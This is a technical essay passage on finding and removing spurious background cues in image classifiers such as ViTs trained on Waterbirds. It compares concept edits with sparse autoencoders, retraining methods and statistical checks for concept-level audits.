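If these figures are the share of concepts on which both students gave the same answer, they agreed on the words about as often as coin flips would. The figures for patches may overstate how well the students agreed. Those models had 100 to 200 concepts, and two people who each flagged 5% of them at random would still agree on about 90%. But patches do make the question easier, because a reviewer can see whether a concept shows feathers or bamboo, while the word "green" could refer to either. The students also worked from different instructions for the two models, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

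Enouen and Galhotra also gave the word concepts to a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which flagged more of them on average than the students did. The prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of dataset bias, without being causally related to what the object is. Under that definition, water is always spurious, even when the classifier is used at the lake. Newer language models would probably apply the definition more consistently, but a list of words doesn't include where the classifier will run.

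BEE's automatic filter has a similar problem. Its list of spurious cues for waterbirds includes "swimming" and "flying". Flying does little to distinguish a gull from a sparrow, so few people would object to removing it as a cue. Swimming is harder to classify because it describes what the bird is doing and is closely connected to what makes it a waterbird.

Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will work well in practice. Their procedure allows only a yes or no for the whole task, so a reviewer could not accept "water" as evidence for ducks and reject "forest" as evidence against them. It would be more useful for two people who know the subject to see each concept's name, images and active patches, and judge it separately for each class. They also need a description of where the model will be used, and a third answer for concepts that are legitimate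 in some settings but not others. Reviewers would often give that answer for "water", and the developer would then have to find out how often ducks leave the water where the model will be used.

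## Removing a spurious concept and measuring again

In *Inside the Visual Mind*, switching off the concepts "tree" and "rock" changed the prediction for a Waterbirds photograph from an incorrect "landbird" with 54% confidence to a correct "waterbird" with 89%. But the people who chose the two concepts already knew the right answer. Repairing the model requires one rule for every image, and that rule can make correct predictions wrong.

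Setting the two concepts to zero moved the log-odds by about 2.25 towards "waterbird". If the edit had the same effect on landbirds standing among similar trees and rocks, it would change the prediction to "waterbird" for every one that the model had classified correctly with less than about 90% confidence. The developer therefore has to measure all four groups again after an edit.

*Inside the Visual Mind* reports that concept editing improved worst-group accuracy across the whole benchmark by 48.2% and beat existing methods by 23.8%. The abstract doesn't give the starting accuracy or specify whether these figures are percentage points. If accuracy started at 48%, a gain of 48.2 points would raise it to 96%, but a relative gain of 48.2% would raise it only to 71%. The figures are probably percentage points, because three of the paper's four authors also wrote the transcoder study by Chen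 and colleagues, which describes a rise from 48% to 71% as a gain of 23%. If so, the unedited model's worst-group accuracy was at most 51.8%. Without the starting accuracy and the results for the other three groups, readers can't judge whether the edit reduced accuracy in those groups, or by how much.

### Four edits with known starting points

Four other studies report accuracy before and after an edit. One of them, *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026), introduces DIAL, a method that removes background directions from CLIP's image embeddings. The "random edit" column gives the results when the researchers switched off randomly chosen concepts instead.

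| Study | Classifier | Worst group before | After | Random edit | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 | 48% | 71% | 22% | Landbirds on land: 98% to 95% |
| Joseph and colleagues, strict rule | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% | Overall: 68.8% to 69.0% |
| Joseph and colleagues, relaxed rule | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.4% | 36.6% | 22.4% | Overall: 68.8% to 70.1% |
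| Yalavarthi and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | Not reported | Average: 68.5% to 71.9% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | Not reported | Average: 83.7% to 82.6% |
| Vitry and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% | Overall: 82.1% to 86.4% |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the classifiers differ and so do the starting points. The last row isn't even a ViT.

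Chen and colleagues find the concepts that matter for training images with water backgrounds, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{water}}$, and those that matter for land backgrounds, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{land}}$. They assume that concepts in both sets describe the bird and that the rest describe the background. The edit sets the rest to their mean values:

$$(\mathcal{C}_{\text{water}} \cup \mathcal{C}_{\text{land}}) \setminus (\mathcal{C}_{\text{water}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{land}})$$

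On the same probe, an ordinary SAE with the same selection rule reached 53% and a BatchTopK SAE 56%. SpLiCE reached 60% after a person removed land words such as "bamboo" and "forest".

The assumption about shared concepts is risky on Waterbirds because 85% of the birds on water in the training set are waterbirds and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. If the researchers used images in those proportions, "webbed feet" could matter only for the water images, and the edit would delete that concept as background. The higher accuracy for waterbirds on land suggests that this did little harm here. A developer could avoid the risk by comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land.

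Joseph and colleagues use a simpler rule. They compare each SAE feature's average activation on images with and without the cue, and set the feature to zero in one layer if the difference exceeds a threshold chosen on validation images. Under their strict criterion, they choose the threshold that gives the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed criterion, they prioritize worst-group accuracy and allow accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%.

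The reported percentages correspond to 144 correctly classified birds out of 642 before the edit, 158 under the strict rule and 235 under the relaxed one, so the strict rule gained 14 birds. The main results table makes the strict result look better than it was by pairing a worst-group accuracy of 24.6% with an overall accuracy of 72.0%. The appendix shows that these figures come from two different SAEs, and the one that reached 72.0% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%.

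The same method worked better on cues that occupy a small part of the image. On CelebA, with gender as the label and blond hair as the cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% under the strict rule and to 86.7% under the relaxed one. Joseph and colleagues also tested written words that mislead CLIP, such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Switching off 495 of 49,152 features raised accuracy on one set of such images from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On two other sets, accuracy rose by 4 and 6 points. Features for written words may be easier to isolate than features for a forest, which can appear as leaves, trunks, shade or general greenness.

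### Removing a subspace with DIAL

DIAL needs no training and no labelled images, only a short description of each background. CLIP's own zero-shot predictions sort the images into a set $P_a$ that seems to show the cue $a$ and a set $N_a$ that doesn't. Each SAE feature $f_j$ then gets a score:

$$S(f_j, a) = \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,P_a} - \bar{z}_j^{\,N_a}\right)\cos(f_j, e_a)$$

The bracket is the difference between the feature's average activations in the two sets, and $e_a$ is the text embedding of the cue. Suppose a "lake" feature averages 1.2 on images with water and 0.2 on the others, and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the embedding of "water background". It then scores 0.30. A "duck" feature may also be more active on images with water, averaging 0.9 against 0.3, but with a cosine of only 0.1 it scores 0.06. The cosine helps to avoid removing features of the bird that merely occur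 with the cue.

Yalavarthi and colleagues keep the highest-scoring features until these account for a chosen share of the total score. After dropping the ones that fit the set badly, they compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the space that the remaining directions span. They then subtract some or all of the embedding's component in that space:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{clean}} = \hat{e} - \lambda\, QQ^{\top}\hat{e}$$

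The strength $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The method edits an image's embedding only if it is unusual for the predicted class, either because it lies far from the class average or because its nearest neighbours belong to different classes.

Projecting out a subspace removes more than setting features to zero. Suppose the "water" direction is (1, 0), a second feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains two units of the first and one of the second, which gives (2.6, 0.8). Setting "water" to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along the water direction. Projection removes that component too, leaving (0, 0.8). This removes more of the spurious cue if the second direction stands for "lake", but cuts away part of a core feature if it stands for "bill". In tests with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of satellite images, projection worked much better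 than zeroing, so the first case was apparently more common.

DIAL more than doubled worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14, but on ViT-B/32 six of the eight alternatives did better. One of the six, Ideal Words, reached 60.3% by averaging each class's text prompts over the two backgrounds, leaving the image embeddings unchanged. Another, TIE, uses a background label for every image and reached 71.4% on ViT-B/32 and 78.8% on ViT-L/14. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds vary too much for a short description to capture.

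The tests also covered two medical image collections, using BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. On skin lesions, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4% while average accuracy stayed about the same. On COVID-19 chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3%, which matches a change from 13 to 14 correct images in a group of 29.

### When an edit only moves the threshold

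Worst-group accuracy can rise without the classifier relying any less on the background. For example, if a developer adds a constant to every waterbird score, the classifier labels more waterbirds on land correctly and more landbirds incorrectly, but it still responds to a forest in the same way.

A rough calculation shows how much of the CLIP probe's gain such a shift could explain. If the scores within each group follow bell curves of the same width, a shift that lowers landbirds on land from 98% to 95% would raise waterbirds on land from 48% to about 64%. Chen and colleagues report 71%, so their edit seems to have done more than shift the scores. But they round to whole percentages, so the shift alone could give anything from 58% to 70%. The ordinary SAE raised both groups, to 99% and 53%, which a shift can't do, although the one-point rise for landbirds may be noise.

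The random edit shows that the choice of concepts matters, but not whether removing the spurious ones does more than move the threshold. It raised accuracy on landbirds on land to 100% and lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, a strong shift towards predicting "landbird". The researchers had drawn the random concepts from the highly active ones, which probably include features of the birds. To test whether the spurious-concept edit only moves the threshold, they would need to leave the activations alone, add a constant to the score until accuracy on landbirds on land also falls to 95%, and compare the other groups. This would take a few minutes and no further training.

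Some edits are threshold shifts by construction. *No Training Wheels* (2025) uses no SAE. Within one class, it subtracts the mean activation of the minority group from that of the majority group, which gives a "bias vector" $v$. It then subtracts $v$ from the model's residual stream. Staying within one class is sensible, since the difference between two groups of waterbirds should mostly reflect their backgrounds. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy with little harm to other groups. But suppose the developer subtracts $v$ from the final vector $y$ of every image, just before a linear layer with weights $w$:

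$$w \cdot (y - v) = w \cdot y - w \cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the difference in score between a duck on a pond and the same duck on a lawn does not change. An edit made earlier in the network can change that difference, because its effect on later blocks varies from image to image.

A developer can also replace an attention head's output with its mean. This again needs no dictionary of concepts. Unlike subtracting a constant, it removes whatever varies in the head's output, so if the head attends to both the pond and the bill, the edit removes information about both.

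Swapping backgrounds shows whether the edit reduced the model's reliance on the background or only moved the decision threshold. Reduced reliance shrinks the average difference between a bird's waterbird scores on water and on land. Moving only the threshold leaves that difference unchanged, even though predictions on the two backgrounds may agree more often.

For the ResNet-18, the published figures rule out a pure threshold shift, which would raise accuracy in one class while lowering it in the other. Vitry and colleagues subtract each flagged concept's contribution and then rescale the activation to its original length. Accuracy in the worse of the two classes rose from 69.1% to 77.6%. If that class is waterbirds and the test set has its usual proportions, accuracy on landbirds must also have risen, from about 86% to 89%.

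Results for the random control varied widely between runs. Over ten runs on Waterbirds, random suppression averaged 43.7% with a standard error of 8.5 points, so targeted suppression did better by about two standard errors. On CelebA, targeted suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random suppression averaged 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, which is too noisy to show whether the choice of concepts mattered. On coloured digits, targeted suppression gave mixed results.

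### The groups on water

Chen and colleagues report the CLIP probe result for two of the four Waterbirds groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on land, as did the study that introduced SpLiCE. The figures therefore don't show the effect on images of birds on water.

Accuracy on landbirds on water would be the most informative number in the table, because the two explanations predict opposite changes in it. Like waterbirds on land, these birds contradict the cue. Their accuracy should rise if the edit removes the background, because water would no longer count as evidence for "waterbird", and fall if the edit merely favours "waterbird". If 80% of them were classified correctly before the edit, then under the bell-curve assumption, the shift that lowers accuracy on landbirds on land by three points would lower theirs to 67%.

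Landbirds on water can also be the worst group before any edit. In the DIAL study, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 was 41.37% before the edit and 52.82% after it. These figures match 933 and 1,191 correct birds out of 2,255, the size of each landbird group in the test set. No whole number of birds out of 642, the size of each waterbird group, gives either percentage. The worst group must therefore be landbirds, almost certainly those on water. Joseph and colleagues found similar overall accuracy with a CLIP model of the same size, but their worst group was one of the two waterbird groups. Different prompts or pretrained weights could explain the difference.

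An audit that reported results only for birds on land would have missed the worst group in the DIAL experiment, landbirds on water, and might have counted an edit that made that group worse as a success. Average accuracy over the whole test set can also obscure such a loss. Landbirds on water make up 39% of the test set, so a ten-point loss in that group lowers the average by less than four points, and a gain among landbirds on land could offset it.

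### What the methods know about the cue

Most of these edits use information that an auditor facing an unknown cue wouldn't have:

| Method | What it needs to know about the cue |
|---|---|
| Transcoder edit by Chen and colleagues | Which training images have water and which have land |
| SAE edit by Joseph and colleagues | The same, plus group labels on validation images |
| SpLiCE | Which words describe the cue |
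| DIAL | A short description of each background |
| DIAL+ | Nothing |
| Suppression by Vitry and colleagues | Nothing, but it needs true class labels and enough mistakes |

DIAL+ searches for spurious features instead of relying on a description. For every image, it sets one SAE feature at a time to zero and records which features change the zero-shot prediction. It then counts how often each of these features changed the prediction on the unusual images that DIAL would edit, and treats the most frequent as spurious. On ViT-L/14 this worked as well as naming the backgrounds, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%. On ViT-B/32 accuracy rose only from 41.4% to 42.3%, which is 20 more birds classified correctly out of 2,255.

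The search can mistake a core feature for a spurious cue, and the benchmark may hide this weakness. A core feature such as "bill" can also change predictions, and it might do so often among unusual images if many of them show birds in odd poses. The count doesn't distinguish the two, so a person still has to look at the features before the method deletes them.

Methods that use background labels show that the model stores the background in a form that an edit can remove, but not that an auditor would have found it without the labels. A developer who has labelled the background in a few hundred images can also use those labels to retrain part of the classifier, so these edits need to outperform that retraining.

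### Repair by training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, changes what training tries to achieve. It minimises the average loss of the group that is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Each group has a weight, and the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses after every step. Suppose all four weights start at 25%, and the losses are 1.2 for waterbirds on land, 0.3 for landbirds on water and 0.1 for each of the other two groups. If the algorithm multiplies each weight by $e^{\text{loss}}$ and rescales them to add up to one, the weight for waterbirds on land rises to 48%. (Real steps are much smaller.) In ordinary training, their 56 images make up 1.2% of the total.

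Group DRO needs a background label for every training image. It also needs something to stop the network from memorising those 56 images. Once a large network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, leaving almost no error for training to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made regularisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights, central to their method.

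Last-layer retraining needs far fewer labels. The developer keeps the trained network frozen and fits a new linear layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Background does not predict the label in this set, so training does not favour weights that rely on it. The method depends on the frozen features containing enough information to tell the birds apart.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared last-layer retraining directly with a concept edit. They trained an SAE on the vectors that enter the final layer, ranked its features by how well their activations correlated with the cue, and set the top 1% to zero. The classifier's weights stayed the same. Both methods got the same number of labelled images from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

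| Data and network | Before | Edit, 25 per group | Retraining, 25 per group | Edit, 200 per group | Retraining, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

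With 25 images per group, the edit did better than retraining in three of the four cases. With 200 per group, retraining matched the edit on ResNet-50 and beat it on AlexNet, an older convolutional network with far fewer layers. This is to be expected, because the edit uses the labels only to pick features, while retraining has to fit a whole layer. For ResNet-50, that means fitting 2,048 weights per class from 100 images. On the skin lesions, retraining on so few images left the worst group with lower accuracy than before the repair.

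The edit worked even with labels from only one class. It reached 81.8% on ResNet-50 using only waterbirds, with 25 images on each of the two backgrounds. This is convenient in medicine, because a clinic can usually find benign lesions with and without coloured patches much more easily than malignant ones.

The test sets contain 100 images per group, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about four points. The five-point lead on Waterbirds with 25 labels could therefore be chance, though the 54-point difference on skin lesions is too large to be. Also, neither network is a ViT. The same edit would run unchanged on a ViT, because its final vector also feeds a linear layer, but these results don't show how well a ViT's SAE would separate bird from background.

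For image-text models, *Project Probe Aggregate* (2025) tunes less than 0.01% of the parameters and needs no group labels for the training images. It reports higher average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods.

### Concept-guided fine-tuning

All the repairs above need either information about the cue or mistakes that reveal it. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, start from the core features instead. They tell the model which parts of an image should matter and treat everything else as background:

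1. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts outlines these concepts in each training image. The researchers drop concepts that it finds in too few images of the class.
3. The outlines of all the concepts together form a mask $S$ for the image.
4. Fine-tuning changes the ViT so that its heatmap matches the mask.

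The heatmap $\Phi$ gives every image patch a relevance between 0 and 1. It comes from AttnLRP, a method that traces the class score back through the attention and MLP blocks. Two terms compare it with the mask, which has $n_{\text{in}}$ patches inside and $n_{\text{out}}$ outside:

$$L_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{p \in S} \log \frac{1}{\Phi_p}, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{p \notin S} \log \frac{1}{1 - \Phi_p}$$

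The first is large when patches inside the mask have low relevance, and the second when patches outside it have high relevance. A third term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class that the model itself predicts. With the weights that the researchers used for every model, the total loss is

$$L = 0.8\,\big(0.5\,L_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{out}}\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

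Suppose the bill and wings of a duck have a relevance of 0.2 and the pond 0.5. The two mask terms contribute 1.31 to the loss. If fine-tuning raises the relevance of the duck's parts to 0.8 and lowers that of the pond to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.19. The background term has the larger weight, so the method prioritizes suppressing the background over highlighting the bird.

The third term preserves the classifier's accuracy. Without it, the heatmaps came to resemble the masks, but accuracy dropped severely. However, if a biased classifier calls a duck on a lawn a landbird, the term rewards it for becoming more confident in that mistake. A developer who has the true labels could use those instead of the model's predictions.

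Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned three ViT-based models on only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and report consistent gains on five test sets outside the training distribution. The sets contain photographs that standard models misclassify, objects in unusual poses and settings, artworks, sketches, and synthetic images that vary an object's position, size and rotation. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images mostly held up. Accuracy also improved on classes left out of the fine-tuning, which suggests that the models learned something more general than where to look for 500 kinds of object.

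None of the five test sets measures worst-group accuracy or isolates the effect of a background, so we can't tell from the gains how the method would do on Waterbirds. The researchers also want the language model to include useful context, and they give "water" as possible evidence for "duck". If "water" gets into the concept list for waterbirds, fine-tuning will strengthen the cue that the developer wanted to remove, so someone has to read the list before fine-tuning starts.

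Heatmaps are also much less useful as a check after this training. The model was adjusted until its AttnLRP maps looked right, so a good-looking map from the same method is no longer independent evidence. The best repair Pahde and colleagues found for black circles on skin images also penalised a ViT for using the wrong area, but accuracy on images with the circle stayed well below accuracy on clean images.

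### Choosing a repair

A concept edit suits a developer who can't retrain the model or has only a few dozen labelled examples, and it is quick to undo. Its main drawback, which is easy to overlook, is that the SAE becomes part of the product. Every prediction passes through the encoder, the edit and, in most versions, the decoder, so reconstruction errors affect all images, not just those with the cue. The developer has to test the whole edited system on images that weren't used to choose the concepts.

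With a hundred or more labelled images per group, last-layer retraining is usually the better first choice. It takes little compute, adds nothing to the model, and did about as well as the edit or better in three of the four comparisons with 100 images per group. If it fails, the frozen features may not separate the birds clearly enough. In that case, switching off the background won't help much either, because the final layer has little else to use.

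Group DRO makes sense when the developer controls the full training run and has a background label for every image. Unlike an edit or a new last layer, it can change the features themselves. Concept-guided fine-tuning can also change them, and it doesn't need cue labels. It suits cues outside the object, such as a pond or a watermark in the corner. It is poorly suited to a colour tint over the whole photograph or traces of JPEG compression, because these also appear inside the object mask.

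Whichever repair the developer picks, the Waterbirds score measures reliance on only one cue. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises most earlier work for assuming a single shortcut, and the repaired classifier may rely more on another one. The developer should therefore repeat the concept search on the repaired model, compare the new ranking with the old one, and next test any concept that has moved up.

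## Checking the audit and deciding on release

Repeating a concept search on a repaired model is useful only if the search works. A concept-level audit can report a cue that the model doesn't rely on or miss one that it does. A wrong list of concepts is hard to tell from a right one, so the auditor has to test the same procedure on cases where the right answer is known.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

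Neuroscientists once placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They point to reports in which heatmaps, probes, SAEs and even causal tests gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

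A ViT with random weights has learned nothing about ponds, but it still turns different images into different activations. For example, blue patches give different vectors from green ones. A linear probe can use such differences to separate many ponds from lawns, and an auditor might then wrongly report that the network has learned to represent water.

SAEs have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs fitted to Pythia language models with SAEs fitted to random versions of those models. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction quality and automatic naming scores.

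A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* suggests that an SAE trained on a random language model still finds features that respond to a single token, and that these are the easiest to describe. The closest equivalent in a ViT may be a feature that responds to any blue patch. Such features could produce a high average naming score, so the auditor should check the particular features on which the audit's conclusions depend.

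Random networks can serve as a baseline. Suppose a probe for "water" is 88% accurate on the finished ViT. The auditor makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, fits the same kind of probe to each, and counts the number $k$ that score at least 88%. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies reaches 88%, $p$ is 1/21, or 4.8%. Méloux and colleagues note that 20 controls are therefore enough to bring $p$ below the usual 5% level, and that several kinds of control need no more than one pass through the network.

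A low p-value here shows that training contributed to the "water" direction. It does not show that the model relies on that direction, because an untrained classifier performs at about chance whichever concept the auditor switches off. The control for reliance is still to ablate the same number of randomly chosen active concepts in the trained model.

The auditor can also check a concept vector by shuffling the labels and fitting the probe again, since a probe with many weights and few images can fit even meaningless labels. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. This works well as a control for claims about single coordinates, but a linear probe would perform just as well after the rotation because its weights can rotate too.

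They trace most of these false findings to evidence that fits several explanations equally well. If every bird in an audit set appears on its matching background, "the model relies on water" and "the model relies on the bill" predict the same outputs, and a thousand more matching images would not separate them. Only images in which the bird and background don't match can show which explanation is right. An auditor who has no such images should report that both explanations remain possible.

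Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will solve the problem without extra statistics. They exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. By that standard, an auditor can search for concepts freely but needs controls before putting a claim about a concept in a release report.

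### Concept vectors that follow a correlated feature

A concept vector can come from a trained network, beat all random controls and still represent the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how easily this happens in *Probing the Probes*. For each of 148 objects, they fitted a probe to a ResNet-50's activations on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For "horse", they then collected images without horses that the probe had labelled "horse" and used 50 of them as the positive examples for a second probe.

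The second probe's training examples contained no horses. On held-out images, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Training on everything except the object was therefore enough to achieve 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 percentage points above chance.

The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. The 0.62 probably overstates how much the ordinary probes depend on spurious features. According to the published procedure, both probes use the same negative examples, which makes their directions more alike, and the first probe determines the second one's positive examples. Some false positives for "horse" may also be cows, whose bodies resemble a horse's.

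Accuracy alone can't confirm that a vector represents its concept. For example, an auditor who fits a "water" vector should test it on images of ponds without ducks and images of ducks on land, and check that it responds only to the ponds.

Two changes to the probe made the vectors follow their concepts more closely: fitting them to outlines of the object, and giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the part of the ordinary vector $v$ that it shares with the second probe's vector $u$, where both have length 1:

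$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

In their example for "car", the ordinary vector appeared to respond to plants and road, and both were much less prominent after the subtraction.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

Concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts and classify from those alone, might seem safe from this kind of error. But a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a bottleneck model gives these values for "webbed feet":

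| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Mallard | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sparrow | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the auditor counts values above 0.5 as "present", the model is right about the feet in all four cases. But the exact values also depend on the background, so the final layer can use information about the background.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) calls this leakage and defines two scores for it. One measures leakage between the concepts and the task, and the other leakage from one concept to another. Both strongly predict how a model behaves when someone intervenes on its concepts, and do so better than existing measures. An auditor can run a simpler check by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones, such as 1 for webbed feet and 0 for none. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using other information in the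 predicted values.

An SAE feature's activation can also vary with the background, so ablating the "webbed feet" feature could lower the waterbird score partly by removing information about the pond. To check, the auditor can paste the same birds onto water and land backgrounds and compare the feature's average activation on each.

### Cues the audit misses

A sparse autoencoder never rewrites an activation exactly, and a spurious cue may lie in what it leaves out. If $x$ is the final vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $r$ the remainder and $\Delta w$ the difference between the two classes' weights, the waterbird's lead divides exactly, apart from a constant:

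$$\Delta w \cdot x = \Delta w \cdot \hat{x} + \Delta w \cdot r$$

Suppose that moving birds from land to water raises the lead by 2.0 on average, with 1.3 coming through $\hat{x}$ and 0.7 through $r$. Ablating SAE features can then reveal at most 65% of the effect. This can happen even when the reconstruction score is good, because a small part of the variance can have a large influence on the decision. In earlier layers, the auditor can get an approximate result by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the effect of the background changes.

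A cue can also be in the dictionary but spread over so many features that none stands out. If 40 features for ripples, reflections, reeds and shades of blue each add 0.05 to the lead, together they add 2.0, but an auditor who examines only features with an effect above 0.2 would find none of them. Switching off groups of features that are often active together helps. The auditor can also compare the combined effect of all the listed concepts with the effect of swapping the background. If the swap changes the lead by 2.0 and the listed concepts account for 0.6, the list is missing most of the cue.

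Testing one cue at a time can also miss a cue that has substitutes, as Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs showed. If either ripples or reeds are enough for a "waterbird" prediction, the auditor can switch off both, or copy the "ripples" activation into an image without reeds. Méloux and colleagues report that exchanging activations between images distinguishes competing explanations better than ablation does, but they add that nobody knows in advance which exchanges will expose a redundant path.

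Some cues are hard to find because nobody would think to name them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many of their "building" vectors responded to the upper corners of the image. They suspect that the network was detecting sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. The corner pattern was easy to see in maps of where each vector responded, but not in their other visualisations. They attribute the fixed position to the way convolutional networks pad the edges of an image. A ViT might learn something similar through its position embeddings.

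To check for invisible cues, such as traces left by the camera, auditors can recompress or resize the audit images and record how the class scores change.

### Planting a cue for the auditor to find

None of these checks shows how often an audit misses a cue that nobody suspects. The auditor needs models with known faults to estimate that. In 2022, MIT News described such a test for methods that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Researchers at MIT altered the training data so that they knew which features mattered, then checked whether the methods found them. Even the most popular methods often missed those features, and some barely matched a random baseline.

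To test a concept-level audit, a colleague can fine-tune several copies of the ViT on images with a planted cue and not tell the auditor what it is. The cues should vary, with a small mark in the images for one copy, a tint over the whole image for another and a type of scenery for a third. A few copies should have no planted cue, so that the auditor can also count false alarms.

Finding every planted cue is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an audit finds all of $n$ independently chosen cues, the true share of such cues that it misses could still be as high as

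$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the 95% confidence level. That is 26% for ten cues and 14% for twenty. Planted cues are probably also cleaner and easier to find than natural ones, so the audit may do worse on a real collection.

### Repeated runs and fresh images

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Feature 412 in one run is unrelated to feature 412 in the next, so the auditor has to match features by the images and patches that activate them. A background concept that appears in all five runs, with a similar effect each time, is a much more reliable finding than one that appears only once. Resampling the audit images takes even less compute than retraining the SAE, since the auditor can reuse the stored activations.

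Searching through many concepts also inflates the largest measured effect. Suppose 1,000 concepts have no real effect on accuracy in a group of 133 images, but switching off any one of them changes 5% of the predictions, in either direction at random. The standard error of each measured effect is then about 2 points. If the effects are independent, the largest measured effect will be about 6 points by chance. The auditor should choose concepts on one set of images and measure their effects on another set not used in the search.

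### Do auditors need sparse autoencoders?

The SAE causes some of these errors because it leaves out part of the activation and varies between runs. An auditor could avoid both problems by examining the network's own neurons. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because they thought neurons mix unrelated concepts, a view that was disputed in 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. The evidence came from InceptionV1, an early convolutional image network with a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's account.

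In another famous case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata, who helped discover this circuit in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses the combination of car and dog features.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but he rates 99–100% of those in the new version as easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that such percentages depend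 on what one counts as a single function.

Goodfire followed it in November with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. In the main test of sparsity, switching off the weakest 92% of the neurons in selected parts of one model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

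inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 language models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a person could not read that many for a single token.

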